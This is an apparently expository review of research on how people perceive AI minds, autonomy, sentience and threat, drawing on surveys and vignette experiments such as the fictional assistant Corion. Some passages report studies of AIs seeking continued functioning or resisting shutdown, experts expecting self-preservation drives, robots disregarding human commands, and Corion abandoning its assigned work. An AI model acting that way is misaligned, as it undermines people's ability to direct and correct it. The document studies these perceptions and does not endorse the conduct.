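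Later researchers have shortened the questionnaire, which can change what it measures. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an eight-item version that keeps the question about a tree. The AIMS survey used only four items, all about machines: whether the average robot has consciousness, the average computer a mind of its own, the average AI intentions and the average digital simulation emotions. Someone who sees a mind in a tree probably sees minds in many things, but a high score on the AIMS items may only reflect a high opinion of computers. The AIMS scores correlated at 0.68 with a separate measure of how much mind people see in current AI, which is unsurprising because the two sets of questions ask nearly the same thing.

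*Techno-animism* is the belief that machines can have spirits. AIMS measured it with two statements, including "Artificial beings contain a spirit". Techno-animism correlated at 0.75 with the machine-only anthropomorphism score, so their effects will be hard to separate in a study that includes both.

### The AIMS regressions

*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) combined the main AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023, for a total of 2,401 US adults. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AI was widespread and rated six forecasts about it from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The paper then regressed each forecast on 26 predictors, which covered demographics, exposure to AI, the psychological measures, perceived threat and support for bans.

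The middle columns below give standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor gave forecasts 0.20 standard deviations higher, with the other predictors held constant.

| Forecast about sentient AI | Mind perception | Anthropomorphism | Techno-animism | Perceived threat | Variance explained by all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
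| People exploit its labour | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 12% |
| People treat it cruelly | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Scientists use it as a research subject | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) | 15% |
| Its welfare is an important issue | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.03 (n.s.) | 35% |
| Advocacy for its rights is necessary | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.06 | 40% |
| Reducing its unhappiness is important | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 (n.s.) | 27% |

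(n.s. = not statistically significant. With 156 coefficients in six regressions, about eight would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, so the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.)

People who saw more mind in current AI expected future AI to suffer more mistreatment and need more protection. But the forecasts were all about what people will do to AI or owe it. Perceived threat was one of the predictors, not an outcome, so these regressions can't show that seeing a mind in AI makes people afraid of it.

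The survey results offer slight evidence on whether people expect AI to take revenge for mistreatment, as the oppressed robots do in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* when they revolt and wipe out humanity. If many people expected revenge, those who foresaw cruelty towards AI should also have felt more threatened by AI. The correlation between the two was −0.01. Perhaps few respondents thought of revenge, or the threat items were too general to detect it.

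### How little the correlations with threat explain

Pauketat and colleagues also report that perceived threat had simple correlations of −0.15 with mind perception, −0.13 with techno-animism, −0.10 with anthropomorphism and −0.08 with exposure to AI. People who saw more mind in AI were slightly less likely to find it threatening.

The correlation between how much mind people see in AI and how much threat they perceive is −0.15. Squaring it shows that the two measures share only about 2% of their variance. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 45% of the people who saw more mind than average would also perceive more threat than average, compared with about 55% of those who saw less mind. A sample of 2,401 respondents is large enough to be confident that the correlation isn't zero, but the correlation would be almost useless for guessing what any one person thinks.

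One reason for caution is that the mind measure averages ratings of four capacities. Two of them, experiencing emotions and having feelings, belong to experience, while thinking analytically and being rational are closer to agency. Someone who thinks AI reasons perfectly but feels nothing gets a middling score, as does someone who thinks it has a moderate ability to do both. The average doesn't distinguish between these two people, although the first is more likely to expect indifference.

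The 2023 AIMS supplement has a different problem. Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who saw more mind in language models perceived less threat, but their index of 14 capacities included being friendly with humans, maintaining human-safe goals and upholding human values. Anyone who thinks AI is friendly gets a higher "mind" score and will naturally find AI less threatening, so the index partly builds in the negative correlation. The researchers suggest studying how fear relates to the self-direction items (seeking power, having motivations and deciding goals), where a positive correlation seems more likely.

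### Belief that an AI wants to keep running

An AI's attempts to stay in operation may be another sign of a threatening mind. *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind* (Vuong, La and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed 2018 data from 266 US residents. Each had described a personal encounter with an AI agent, in response to prompts on topics such as planning, surprising activity or showing emotion. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that this AI "seeks continued functioning" and that it "has a mind of its own".

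The more people agreed with the first statement, the more they agreed with the second. The researchers' model also included familiarity with AI, scored from 1 (extremely familiar) to 5 (not familiar at all):

predicted mind rating = 1.12 + 0.58 × continuation − 0.06 × familiarity score × continuation

The coefficient of 0.58 applies to a familiarity score of zero, which nobody in the study could have. For extremely familiar people, each extra point of agreement about continued functioning went with 0.52 more points on the mind rating (0.58 − 0.06). For people with no familiarity, it went with 0.28 more points (0.58 − 0.30). Going from complete disagreement to complete agreement raises the predicted mind rating from 1.64 to 3.72 in the first group and from 1.40 to 2.52 in the second.

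The difference between the groups is less certain than the overall association. The model has no separate term for familiarity, so it could show a steeper slope if familiar people saw more mind in AI regardless of what they believed about its survival. The sample is also unusual, because the prompts asked for encounters in which an AI had seemed to have some mental quality.

As a measure of expected motive, the result probably separates people who think AI has no goals from everyone else. Someone who believes an AI wants to keep running attributes at least one goal to it. But that goal could serve benevolent, indifferent or hostile ends, as could an AI's resistance to being switched off.

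### Autonomy and suspicion

*Suspicious of AI?* (2025), a study of conspiracy beliefs, comes closest to measuring whether people expect hostility. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues surveyed 300 people online about ten alleged plots. Five had human plotters, such as governments that use AI to monitor citizens. In the other five, the plotter was AI itself, as in the statement "AI intentionally collects human information in order to monitor and control humanity". People who agree with that statement attribute an unfriendly purpose to AI. Average agreement across all ten items was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little below the midpoint.

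People who thought AI can operate without human help tended to believe in the plots more (a correlation of 0.32), and those who thought AI's interests match those of humans tended to believe in them less (−0.19). Belief in the plots correlated with AI's perceived intelligence at only 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Perceived autonomy and matching interests were almost unrelated to each other (0.04), so many people could believe that AI acts alone and also that it shares humanity's interests. Zhao and colleagues went on to vary both properties in experiments.

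Answers about human plotters and AI plotters correlated at 0.78, and the researchers combined them into one score, which makes it hard to isolate beliefs about AI's own motives. Someone who distrusts governments and thinks AI is only their instrument could score fairly high. The public data include separate answers to the five AI items, so a reanalysis could subtract each person's average agreement with the human plots from their average agreement with the AI plots, then test whether perceived autonomy still predicts the difference. This would take little work and come closer to measuring expected hostility. It would still miss expected indifference, because plotting against people requires some interest in them.

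### Knowledge, use and science fiction

Different kinds of familiarity with AI predict different attitudes toward it. Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that people who were more comfortable with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Yet AI experts who knew more about the safety literature tended to be more concerned. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Those more familiar with it were slightly less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variance).

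Field's survey also asked about goals. Thirty-seven percent of respondents agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Among experts who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% expected tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. One respondent listed as a top misconception the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies", which rejects hostility but does not rule out indifference.

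Safety researchers in Field's survey differed from other experts much more on whether people overstate AI's risks than on whether AI would develop self-preservation drives. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether such drives would emerge, compared with 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for industry staff. On whether people overstate the risks, the averages were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57. Many experts apparently accept that AI may develop these drives without thinking this very dangerous. The differences may not mean that learning the arguments changes people's minds about AI's goals, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

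Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the US public how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience in 2024. The median answer was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Researchers also thought it less likely that AI would never have subjective experience, with a median of 10% compared with the public's 25%.

The groups disagreed more about whether capable AI needs feelings. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no ability in the survey that most researchers thought required it. People who think great ability requires feelings may have trouble imagining an AI that could outmanoeuvre humanity and feel nothing about it. Researchers should find this easier to imagine, and so may be more open to expecting indifference,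 but the survey didn't cover this.

The public was also more likely than researchers to think that experience would make AI more dangerous. However, each respondent saw only a random seven of the 14 statements in that part of the survey, so this comparison is based on about half of each sample.

Exposure to AI and to stories about it is harder to interpret because AIMS averaged two questions, one about how often people interact with AI that responds to them and another about how often they read or watch material about AI, from films and comics to conference papers. Someone who watches many films about AI could get the same score as a machine-learning engineer. The score correlated at 0.40 with seeing mind in AI but only at −0.08 with perceived threat.

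The AIMS supplement offers little evidence that science fiction makes people fear hostile machines, even though the genre often casts them as villains. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who agreed that "Reality matches science fiction" perceived slightly more risk from AI, but this belief was more strongly associated with trust and positive feelings. Self-described science fiction fans also tended to feel more positive towards AI and more concerned about its treatment. They may already like technology, and they have probably encountered more friendly robots in fiction than other people have. To test whether science fiction affects the motives people expect AI to have, a survey could ask which stories they know best and what the machines in those stories wanted.

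Liking AI doesn't rule out fearing it. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* reports that people with negative attitudes towards AI in general were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. But among women in a Serbian sample, positive attitudes also predicted this belief. This may be because people who like AI know more about its risks.

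### Loneliness, religion, politics, age and country

Guingrich and Graziano found that lonely people had less favourable views of AI's effects on society, as did people higher in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. In their survey, described by Hedrih, half of the participants chatted with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering. The result doesn't refute the three-factor theory's suggestion that lonely people might see AI as kind, since a lonely person could think a chatbot kind and still expect AI to be bad for society. It may also reflect a generally gloomy outlook. A researcher can check this by asking how much people worry about something unrelated, such as earthquakes, and seeing whether loneliness predicts that worry equally well.

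Religious people seem to be somewhat warier of AI. *God or the Machine?* (2026) links higher religiosity to more anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and to more negative attitudes in a study of AI as a threat among 411 religious Americans. The American study examined belief that humans are made in God's image and aversion to "playing God" as possible reasons. Both are objections to humans building AI, so a believer could hold them while expecting AI to have no goals. In the AIMS regressions, non-religious people were more likely to expect cruelty towards sentient AI, with a standardised coefficient of 0.08.

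In the combined AIMS data from 2021 and 2023, more conservative respondents perceived more threat, with a correlation of 0.17, slightly stronger than the correlation with mind perception. In YouGov's later polls, liberals' concern about AI ending humanity rose well above conservatives' by 2026, which suggests that the pattern has since reversed, though the polls asked a different question. Such political differences probably reflect which side is currently criticising AI companies more than how people on either side imagine an AI's goals.

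Age, gender, politics, religion and exposure were among the most consistent predictors of attitudes in the AIMS supplement. In the main waves, older people were more likely to expect humans to exploit AI and to think that AI would need advocates (standardised coefficient 0.09 for each). Women were a little more likely than men to expect AI welfare to become an important issue (0.04). These findings don't concern fear of AI, and the effects are too small to support claims such as "older people expect AI to be hostile".

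Comparisons between countries are even less direct. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* reports that, among 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, those who attributed more agency and more experience to AI were more likely to call it conscious. Experience mattered more for judgments about current AI, and agency for judgments about future AI. Countries differed more over whether AI is conscious now than over whether it will be. People who saw more mind in AI also described it in more emotional language, which could be affectionate or frightened.

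Zhao and colleagues found differences in AI conspiracy beliefs between 400 American and 397 Chinese participants, but the samples also differed in education and age. About 92% of the Chinese participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57% of the Americans, and the Chinese participants were almost seven years younger on average. Researchers would have to match participants on education and age before attributing the difference in beliefs to culture.

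### Why these correlations can mislead

Most Americans surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues said that an AI with feelings would be more dangerous than one without. In the AIMS surveys, however, people who attributed more mind to AI felt less threatened by it. The two results are compatible because in the first, each person compared two imagined AIs, while the second compares different people, who may also differ in how much they like AI.

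Seeing a mind in an AI could also raise both fear and sympathy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each standard deviation of perceived mind directly adds 0.10 standard deviations of fear, because a mind might rebel, but also adds 0.50 standard deviations of trust. If each standard deviation of trust removes 0.50 standard deviations of fear, the total effect on fear is 0.10 − (0.50 × 0.50) = −0.15, which matches the AIMS correlation. A small negative correlation is therefore possible even if perceived minds frighten people. Asking separately about benevolent and hostile motives would help distinguish the two effects.

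Some people pick high numbers on any scale, which can also distort the figures by pushing correlations between similarly worded questions upwards. In AIMS this would have hidden part of the negative relationship between mind and threat, so the true correlation could be more negative than −0.15. It might also have inflated Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.32 between autonomy and conspiracy beliefs. It probably can't explain all of that correlation, because their questions about intelligence and transparency also used seven-point scales and showed almost no correlation with conspiracy beliefs. Including some statements for which agreement means *less* threat would reduce the problem.

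Fear of AI may also affect how much mind people see in it. A frightened person might imagine an intention behind AI's behaviour to make sense of it, or might deny that AI has a mind because the idea is disturbing. The AIMS researchers raise the second possibility. They also cite an earlier study in which people who felt that AI threatened human identity saw more mind in it, the reverse of the pattern for fear of harm. The AIMS surveys can't show which belief changed first because each wave sampled different people.

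A better study would question the same people twice, perhaps six months apart. It would measure agency and experience separately, use an anthropomorphism questionnaire that includes trees and animals, and ask about each of the four motives. If seeing experience in AI makes people expect hostility, high experience ratings in the first survey should predict a rise in expected hostility by the second, among people who started out equally fearful. If fear comes first, early fear should predict a later rise in perceived experience. The study would need a large sample. Detecting even a simple correlation of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 780 people, and researchers would have to recruit more than that because some people always drop out before the second survey.

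## How to test which features of an AI make it seem threatening

Surveys can show which people feel threatened by AI, but not which features of an AI cause the feeling. For example, people who see more mind in AI also spend more time with it, and either difference might explain how much they fear it.

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose 400 people each toss a coin. Those who get heads read about an AI with feelings, and the rest read about the same AI without them. The two groups should contain roughly equal numbers of enthusiasts, worriers and science fiction fans, and should also be alike in ways nobody thought to measure. If the first group then finds AI more threatening, and the gap is too large to be chance, the description caused it. People's existing fear of AI can't explain the gap, because it didn't affect which description they read.

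Randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of an AI doesn't ensure that each description changes only one belief. Someone who reads that an AI makes its own decisions may also conclude that it is clever, unpredictable and hard to switch off, and any of these beliefs could be the one that frightens them. Few experiments have asked what people think an AI wants, so most of the evidence is about whether people feel threatened or uneasy, rather than whether they expect the AI to be hostile or indifferent.

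### An assistant called Corion

Janet Pauketat and three colleagues tried to separate *autonomy*, the capacity to govern oneself, from *sentience*, the capacity to sense and feel. The two often appear together in stories about AI, and are close to agency and experience, respectively. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which they presented in April 2026, covers three pilot studies with 374 US adults and four vignette experiments with 2,702.

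The pilots established what ordinary people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people wrote definitions, connecting autonomy with independence, freedom and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. Another 100 people ranked mental capacities by how well they fitted each word. For autonomy they favoured free will, independence from others and the ability to change one's own goals. For sentience they favoured emotions, pain and pleasure, but free will, human-like intelligence and life also ranked highly. Many people apparently think that a being with feelings also makes its own choices, which caused problems later. The last 150 people tested drafts of the descriptions.

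All the descriptions were of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and summarises information. Each consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion "can turn themselves on at any time" and acts independently of others. When the breeze cools the room, it switches itself on, abandons its maths and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone needs another calculation. The sentient Corion has "unlimited sensing capacities" and moods that range from mild irritation to intense excitement. It takes great pleasure in the breeze and is happy for the rest of the day, while the non-sentient Corion feels nothing.

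In the first two experiments, everyone then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Both groups read this story, so the story can't by itself explain a difference between them. But it may have changed how people reacted to sentience, since an AI with feelings could resent such treatment or deserve sympathy for it. A version with an uneventful day would show whether the unfair treatment affected that reaction.

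Finally, participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and general mental capacities from 0 to 100. They also used seven-point scales to answer questions about how people should treat AI, whether AI may be harmful and whether governments should ban some advanced kinds.

### Varying one feature at a time

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy, with 254 participants. They rated the autonomous Corion's autonomy at 74.7 on average and the non-autonomous Corion's at 11.6, so the description worked. Those who read about the autonomous version also rated AI as more harmful, by about half a point on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.90 points; *d* = 0.28). If one person from each group were picked at random, the one who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI about 58% of the time.

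Experiment 2 varied only sentience, with 256 new participants, and perceived harm again rose by about half a point (*d* = 0.32, interval from 0.12 to 0.93 points). Based on these two results, autonomy and sentience seem equally threatening.

But each experiment changed how people saw both features, not just the one it was meant to change. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient than the other group did, although the description didn't mention feelings. People who read that it was sentient rated it about 37 points more autonomous. The sentient Corion might therefore have seemed threatening only because readers assumed it would also act on its own.

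### Varying both features together

To separate the effects of autonomy and sentience, the researchers told everyone in Experiments 3 and 4 about both features. Each participant read about a Corion that had neither feature, only autonomy, only sentience, or both. To measure the effect of autonomy, they compared everyone who read about an autonomous Corion with everyone who didn't. About half of each group had read that Corion was sentient, so sentience could no longer explain the difference.

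The results are *F* statistics, which compare the difference between groups with the variation within them. With two groups of similar size, *d* is about 2 × √(*F* / residual degrees of freedom). For autonomy and perceived harm in Experiment 3, that gives 2 × √(10.44 / 737) = 0.24. The table uses this conversion for Experiments 3 and 4.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Autonomy and support for bans | Sentience and support for bans |
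|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (autonomy only) | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | 0.12 (n.s.) | not varied |
| 2 (sentience only) | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 (both) | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.06 (n.s.) | −0.15 |
| 4 (both) | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |

(Effects are in *d*; n.s. = not statistically significant. An *F* statistic has no sign, so the non-significant values in Experiments 3 and 4 show only the size of an effect and not its direction.)

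Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience raised perceived harm only in Experiment 2, where readers had to guess whether Corion was autonomous. The researchers therefore conclude that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does. On their account, sentience can frighten people indirectly, by leading them to assume autonomy. The ratings of Corion fit this explanation. Sentience raised perceived autonomy by a *d* of 1.64 in Experiment 2 but only by about 0.4 in the later experiments, where its effect on perceived harm also nearly vanished.

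Timing is another possible explanation, as the researchers note that they ran Experiment 3 after the release of ChatGPT, when news coverage of AI had changed. They also suspected that the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", used in the first three experiments, might clash with readers' existing ideas. In Experiment 4 they removed the labels and roughly doubled the sample, but sentience still had no clear effect on perceived harm.

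The evidence that autonomy matters more than sentience is weaker than the pattern of significant and non-significant results suggests. Weighted by sample size, Experiments 3 and 4 together give an effect (*d*) of about 0.15 for autonomy and at most 0.05 for sentience. If sentience raised perceived harm by 0.05, the gap between the two effects would be about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. If sentience slightly lowered perceived harm, the gap would be larger and more convincing. The effect of autonomy is small in either case. If each person who read about the autonomous Corion were randomly paired with someone who read about the non-autonomous one, the first would see more harm in only about 54% of pairs.

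In the paper's meta-analysis, which statistically pools results across all outcomes, sentience had a larger average effect (0.90) than autonomy (0.70). This does not show that sentience is the more threatening feature, because only six of the 42 pooled effects concern perceived harm. The averages are high mainly because both descriptions strongly changed beliefs about Corion's mind, and sentience changed those beliefs most.

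The experiments also help interpret the negative correlation between mind and threat in the AIMS surveys. In Experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous made people see much more mind in it and slightly more threat in AI, so the correlation doesn't mean that giving an AI more of a mind would reassure people. The description also made participants more likely to agree that AI deserves respect and fair treatment.

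### What the harm and ban questions leave out

The three harm questions came from the AIMS survey and asked about "Robots/AIs" in general. Nobody rated how dangerous Corion itself was. The experiments therefore measured how much a description of one fictional assistant changed opinions of all AI. Opinions of Corion would probably have changed more, because someone could find the autonomous Corion alarming and still think most AI is safe.

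The questions also did not ask why AI might be harmful. Corion shows few signs of malice, since it uses its freedom only to read about the weather. But it does abandon the calculations it was built for, which is a mild case of misalignment. Some readers may have expected indifference, imagining a stronger AI that neglects people's needs in the same way, while others may have thought of robot rebellions.

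A repeat of Experiment 4 could settle whether autonomy makes people expect indifference or hostility. It would only need to add the four statements about motive, reworded to describe Corion. If people expect indifference, more of those who think Corion has aims should agree that people don't matter to it. If they expect hostility, more should agree that it wants to harm or rule people.

Autonomy barely changed support for bans, although people who saw more harm in AI were also much more likely to support them (correlations from 0.45 to 0.58). Fear could still influence policy views. Even if the whole correlation of about 0.5 were causal, a rise of 0.15 in perceived harm would raise support for bans by only about 0.08, and the two large experiments combined would miss an effect of that size about half the time. The questions also concerned bans on developments such as AI-enhanced humans and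 sentient AI, but a person who had just read about an AI that turns itself on might prefer a rule that every AI must have an off switch.

Sentience increased support for bans in Experiment 2, decreased it in Experiment 3 and did not change it in Experiment 4. The results are too inconsistent to cite any one of these experiments alone as evidence that sentient AI makes people want tougher laws.

### Earlier experiments on robots, computers and gadgets

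Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They told one group that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the other group that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

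These results agree with the Corion experiments on threat but not on policy, since Corion's autonomy didn't increase support for bans. One likely reason is that Złotowski and colleagues combined autonomy with disobedience. Corion turned itself on and chose its own reading, but it never refused an order. A robot that can ignore commands gives people a more obvious reason to stop the research. But people can't tell a robot's motive from its disobedience, just as they can't from its resistance to being switched off. An experiment could separate autonomy from disobedience by adding a robot that plans its own work but always stops when told to.

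*Feeling robots and human zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012), a well-known older study, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people a questionnaire about a fictional supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One group read only that it was like a normal computer but much more powerful. Another read that it could feel "hunger, fear and other emotions", and a third that it could act independently, control itself and plan ahead. Participants then rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.27 for the computer with feelings, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 1.22 for the one that was only more powerful.

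The computer's feelings unsettled people, but its agency didn't. Gray and Wegner argue that people expect machines to lack feelings and are disturbed when one has them. They also tested the reverse case, a man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear. He made people more uneasy (2.88) than a normal man did (1.88), while a man who couldn't plan or make goals was hardly more unsettling than the normal one (1.98). But unease is different from perceived threat. People can find a wax figure creepy without feeling threatened by it, and can fear a runaway lorry without finding it creepy.

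An AI that plans well and feels nothing is close to the indifferent AI that safety researchers fear. People would probably find that combination chilling in a human being but may find it normal in a computer, so a feeling of creepiness is unlikely to alert them to such an AI.

The supercomputer study had only about 15 people in each group, with an average age of 19. In four later online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) also found that people thought robots with feelings were eerier than robots that plan. But they found planning robots eerier than robots without minds, so agency was more unsettling than the supercomputer study had suggested. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots*, which reports two experiments that showed some participants a robot in a harmful situation, suggests that the unease could come from the robot's human-like imperfection rather than from descriptions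 of its mind. If so, a computer that feels fear might be unsettling partly because fear is a weakness.

Unpredictable behaviour could also make a machine seem threatening. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people see minds in things they can't predict. According to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, participants who read about gadgets anthropomorphised unpredictable ones significantly more than predictable ones. This result doesn't show that the gadgets seemed dangerous. The same article notes that people also find a thing more predictable once they have anthropomorphised it, so seeing a mind in a gadget may relieve the discomfort that prompted it.

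In the theory behind the gadget experiments, an agent that behaves unpredictably also seems autonomous, according to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. An agent that behaves autonomously may also seem unpredictable. Corion, an assistant that wakes up because of a breeze and drops its maths to read about wind, is hard to predict, so participants may have reacted to its unpredictability rather than its independence.

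An experimenter could separate the effects of autonomy and unpredictability by writing a predictable version of the autonomous Corion, which switches itself on at eight every morning and always chooses the oldest unfinished task. Another version, unpredictable but not autonomous, would run only when someone started it and take anywhere from a second to a day to answer. If the predictable version still made AI seem more harmful and the unpredictable one didn't, autonomy itself would be the cause.

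### Stating a chatbot's motive

These experiments all changed what an AI could do or feel and left people to guess its motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead told people, before they talked to a chatbot, that its motives were caring, neutral or manipulative.

In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn reports that the caring and neutral statements strongly directed what users believed, but doesn't make the same claim for the manipulative one. Users who imagined a caring motive tended to find the chatbot more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger when the chatbot was more sophisticated and humanlike. So a single sentence can change the motive people see in an AI, at least when it describes the AI as caring or neutral and the AI's behaviour doesn't contradict it.

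The three motives don't exactly match the four expectations about advanced AI. "Caring" is benevolent, but "neutral" could describe a chatbot with no goals or one whose goals don't include the user. A manipulative chatbot might be hostile, if it enjoys deceiving people, but it might equally be indifferent, if it is trying to sell them something without caring what happens to them. A follow-up study comparing hostility with indifference would need to state why the chatbot manipulates people.

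Pataranutaporn told MIT News that describing an AI also changes how people behave towards it, which changes how the AI responds. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may confide in it and receive a warmer reply, which seems to confirm the expectation. When participants talk to the AI live, random assignment still shows the total effect of the description, but part of that effect comes from differences in the conversations. To isolate how the stated motive changes people's judgement, researchers should show everyone the same recorded exchange.

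Context can also change beliefs about AI minds without any conversation. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Cognitive Science Society, 2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 US adults without AI expertise to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained that language models predict the next word, one gave tips for using them as tools, and one presented them as companions and compared talking to them with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you". Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models were of 40 mental activities.

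The companion video raised the average rating to 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who watched no video. Average ratings also rose from 2.66 to 3.05 for capacities the video never mentioned, including having intentions and telling right from wrong. The machine and tool videos had no reliable effect, with averages of 2.80 and 2.90. Perhaps most participants already thought of language models as machines or tools, so they learned little from these videos.

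Chen and colleagues' companion video attributed both a mind and a kind motive to language models, and their study didn't measure threat. It therefore can't show whether people would fear an AI that seemed to have a mind but no kindness. Friendly, human-like presentation may even reassure people. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) found that an AI financial adviser's human-like qualities indirectly reduced perceived risk by increasing trust. A fourth video could present language models as social agents that talk like friends but are indifferent to what happens to the user. If perceived threat rose after that video but not after the original companion video, the cause would be the motive rather than the mind.

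### Checks to make before relying on a result

The description may also have changed how powerful the AI seemed. An AI that acts "completely independently" may sound harder to stop, and the sentient Corion's "unlimited sensing capacities" could suggest an assistant that hears every conversation in the building. In both cases, people might fear what Corion can do, regardless of what goals they think it has. Experiments that vary an AI's intelligence face the same problem.

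It is better to hold the AI's power constant by stating it in the description than to ask participants how much damage Corion could do if it tried and adjust for their answers statistically. The adjustment can mislead because the description influences the answers, and people who think an AI is powerful may differ in other ways from people who don't. Every version could say that Corion runs on a single laptop with no internet connection, or every version could say that it controls a power grid. If autonomy raises perceived threat only in the power grid versions, people are worried about autonomy combined with power.

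Participants in the Corion experiments answered the harm questions minutes after reading about Corion, when the description was fresh and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. To test whether the change in what people expect from AI lasts, researchers could survey the same participants again a month later without mentioning Corion. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 700 people in each of two groups, or about 2,800 in each if the effect had halved by the second survey.

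The researchers call their approach "science fiction science" and acknowledge that people may react differently to systems they actually use than to the fictional Corion. The descriptions of Corion were also extreme. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the sentient version's sentience at 69 out of 100, whereas Ladak and colleagues found that even the real system rated most capable of feeling, a robot dog called Jennie, came far below an ant. Real systems are less distant from Corion on autonomy. In the AIMS supplement, language models' average rating for deciding their own goals was about midway between the autonomy ratings of the two Corions in Experiment 1. A realistic change, such as an update that lets a chatbot run errands unsupervised, would probably alter perceived autonomy less than the Corion descriptions did.

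People may also judge a real system by its company, reputation and news coverage, any of which could matter more than its autonomy. Researchers could test this by accurately describing several existing products, such as a chatbot, a self-driving car and a coding agent, and randomly varying which true facts people read. For example, half could read that the coding agent can work for hours without supervision, and the other half could read how many programming languages it supports. If reading about autonomy makes all three products seem more threatening, the finding doesn't depend on Corion. If it makes only the car seem more threatening, people may be thinking of crashes rather than the AI's goals.

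## How to test whether people expect a smarter AI to be kinder

In the Corion experiments, autonomy made AI seem a little more harmful, but nobody asked participants whether Corion would care about people. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, came closer to that question. In nine studies with 3,895 people in the UK, they varied how intelligent an AI was and asked participants how moral they thought it would be. In every study, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they should infer little about an AI's goals from its intelligence.

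Myers and Everett call all nine studies preregistered, which means that they recorded their plans before collecting data. Their supplement lists one study as not preregistered but links to a registration for it. There is also a discrepancy in the sample sizes, which add up to 3,913. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter.

### Forecasts of brilliant and mediocre AI

In Pilot A, 331 people read one of two summaries of what experts supposedly expect. The optimistic one predicted that AI would become far more intelligent than any human, possibly soon. The pessimistic one predicted that AI would not become smart in the way people are, and said that chatbots repeat words without understanding them. Everyone then answered questions about near-future AI on scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

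Readers of the optimistic forecast rated AI's morality 3.20 on average, compared with 2.57 among readers of the pessimistic one (*d* = 0.48). They also trusted AI more (3.80 vs. 3.26), but thought it was more dangerous (5.08 vs. 4.05, *d* = 0.70).

For the morality question, readers rated how far AI would support the ethical values that humans agree are important, so a higher score is some evidence that people expect benevolence. But the score of 3.20 is below the scale's midpoint. On a separate scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant as moral as a human, the same readers put AI at −1.16. They expected brilliant AI to be more moral than mediocre AI but less moral than a human.

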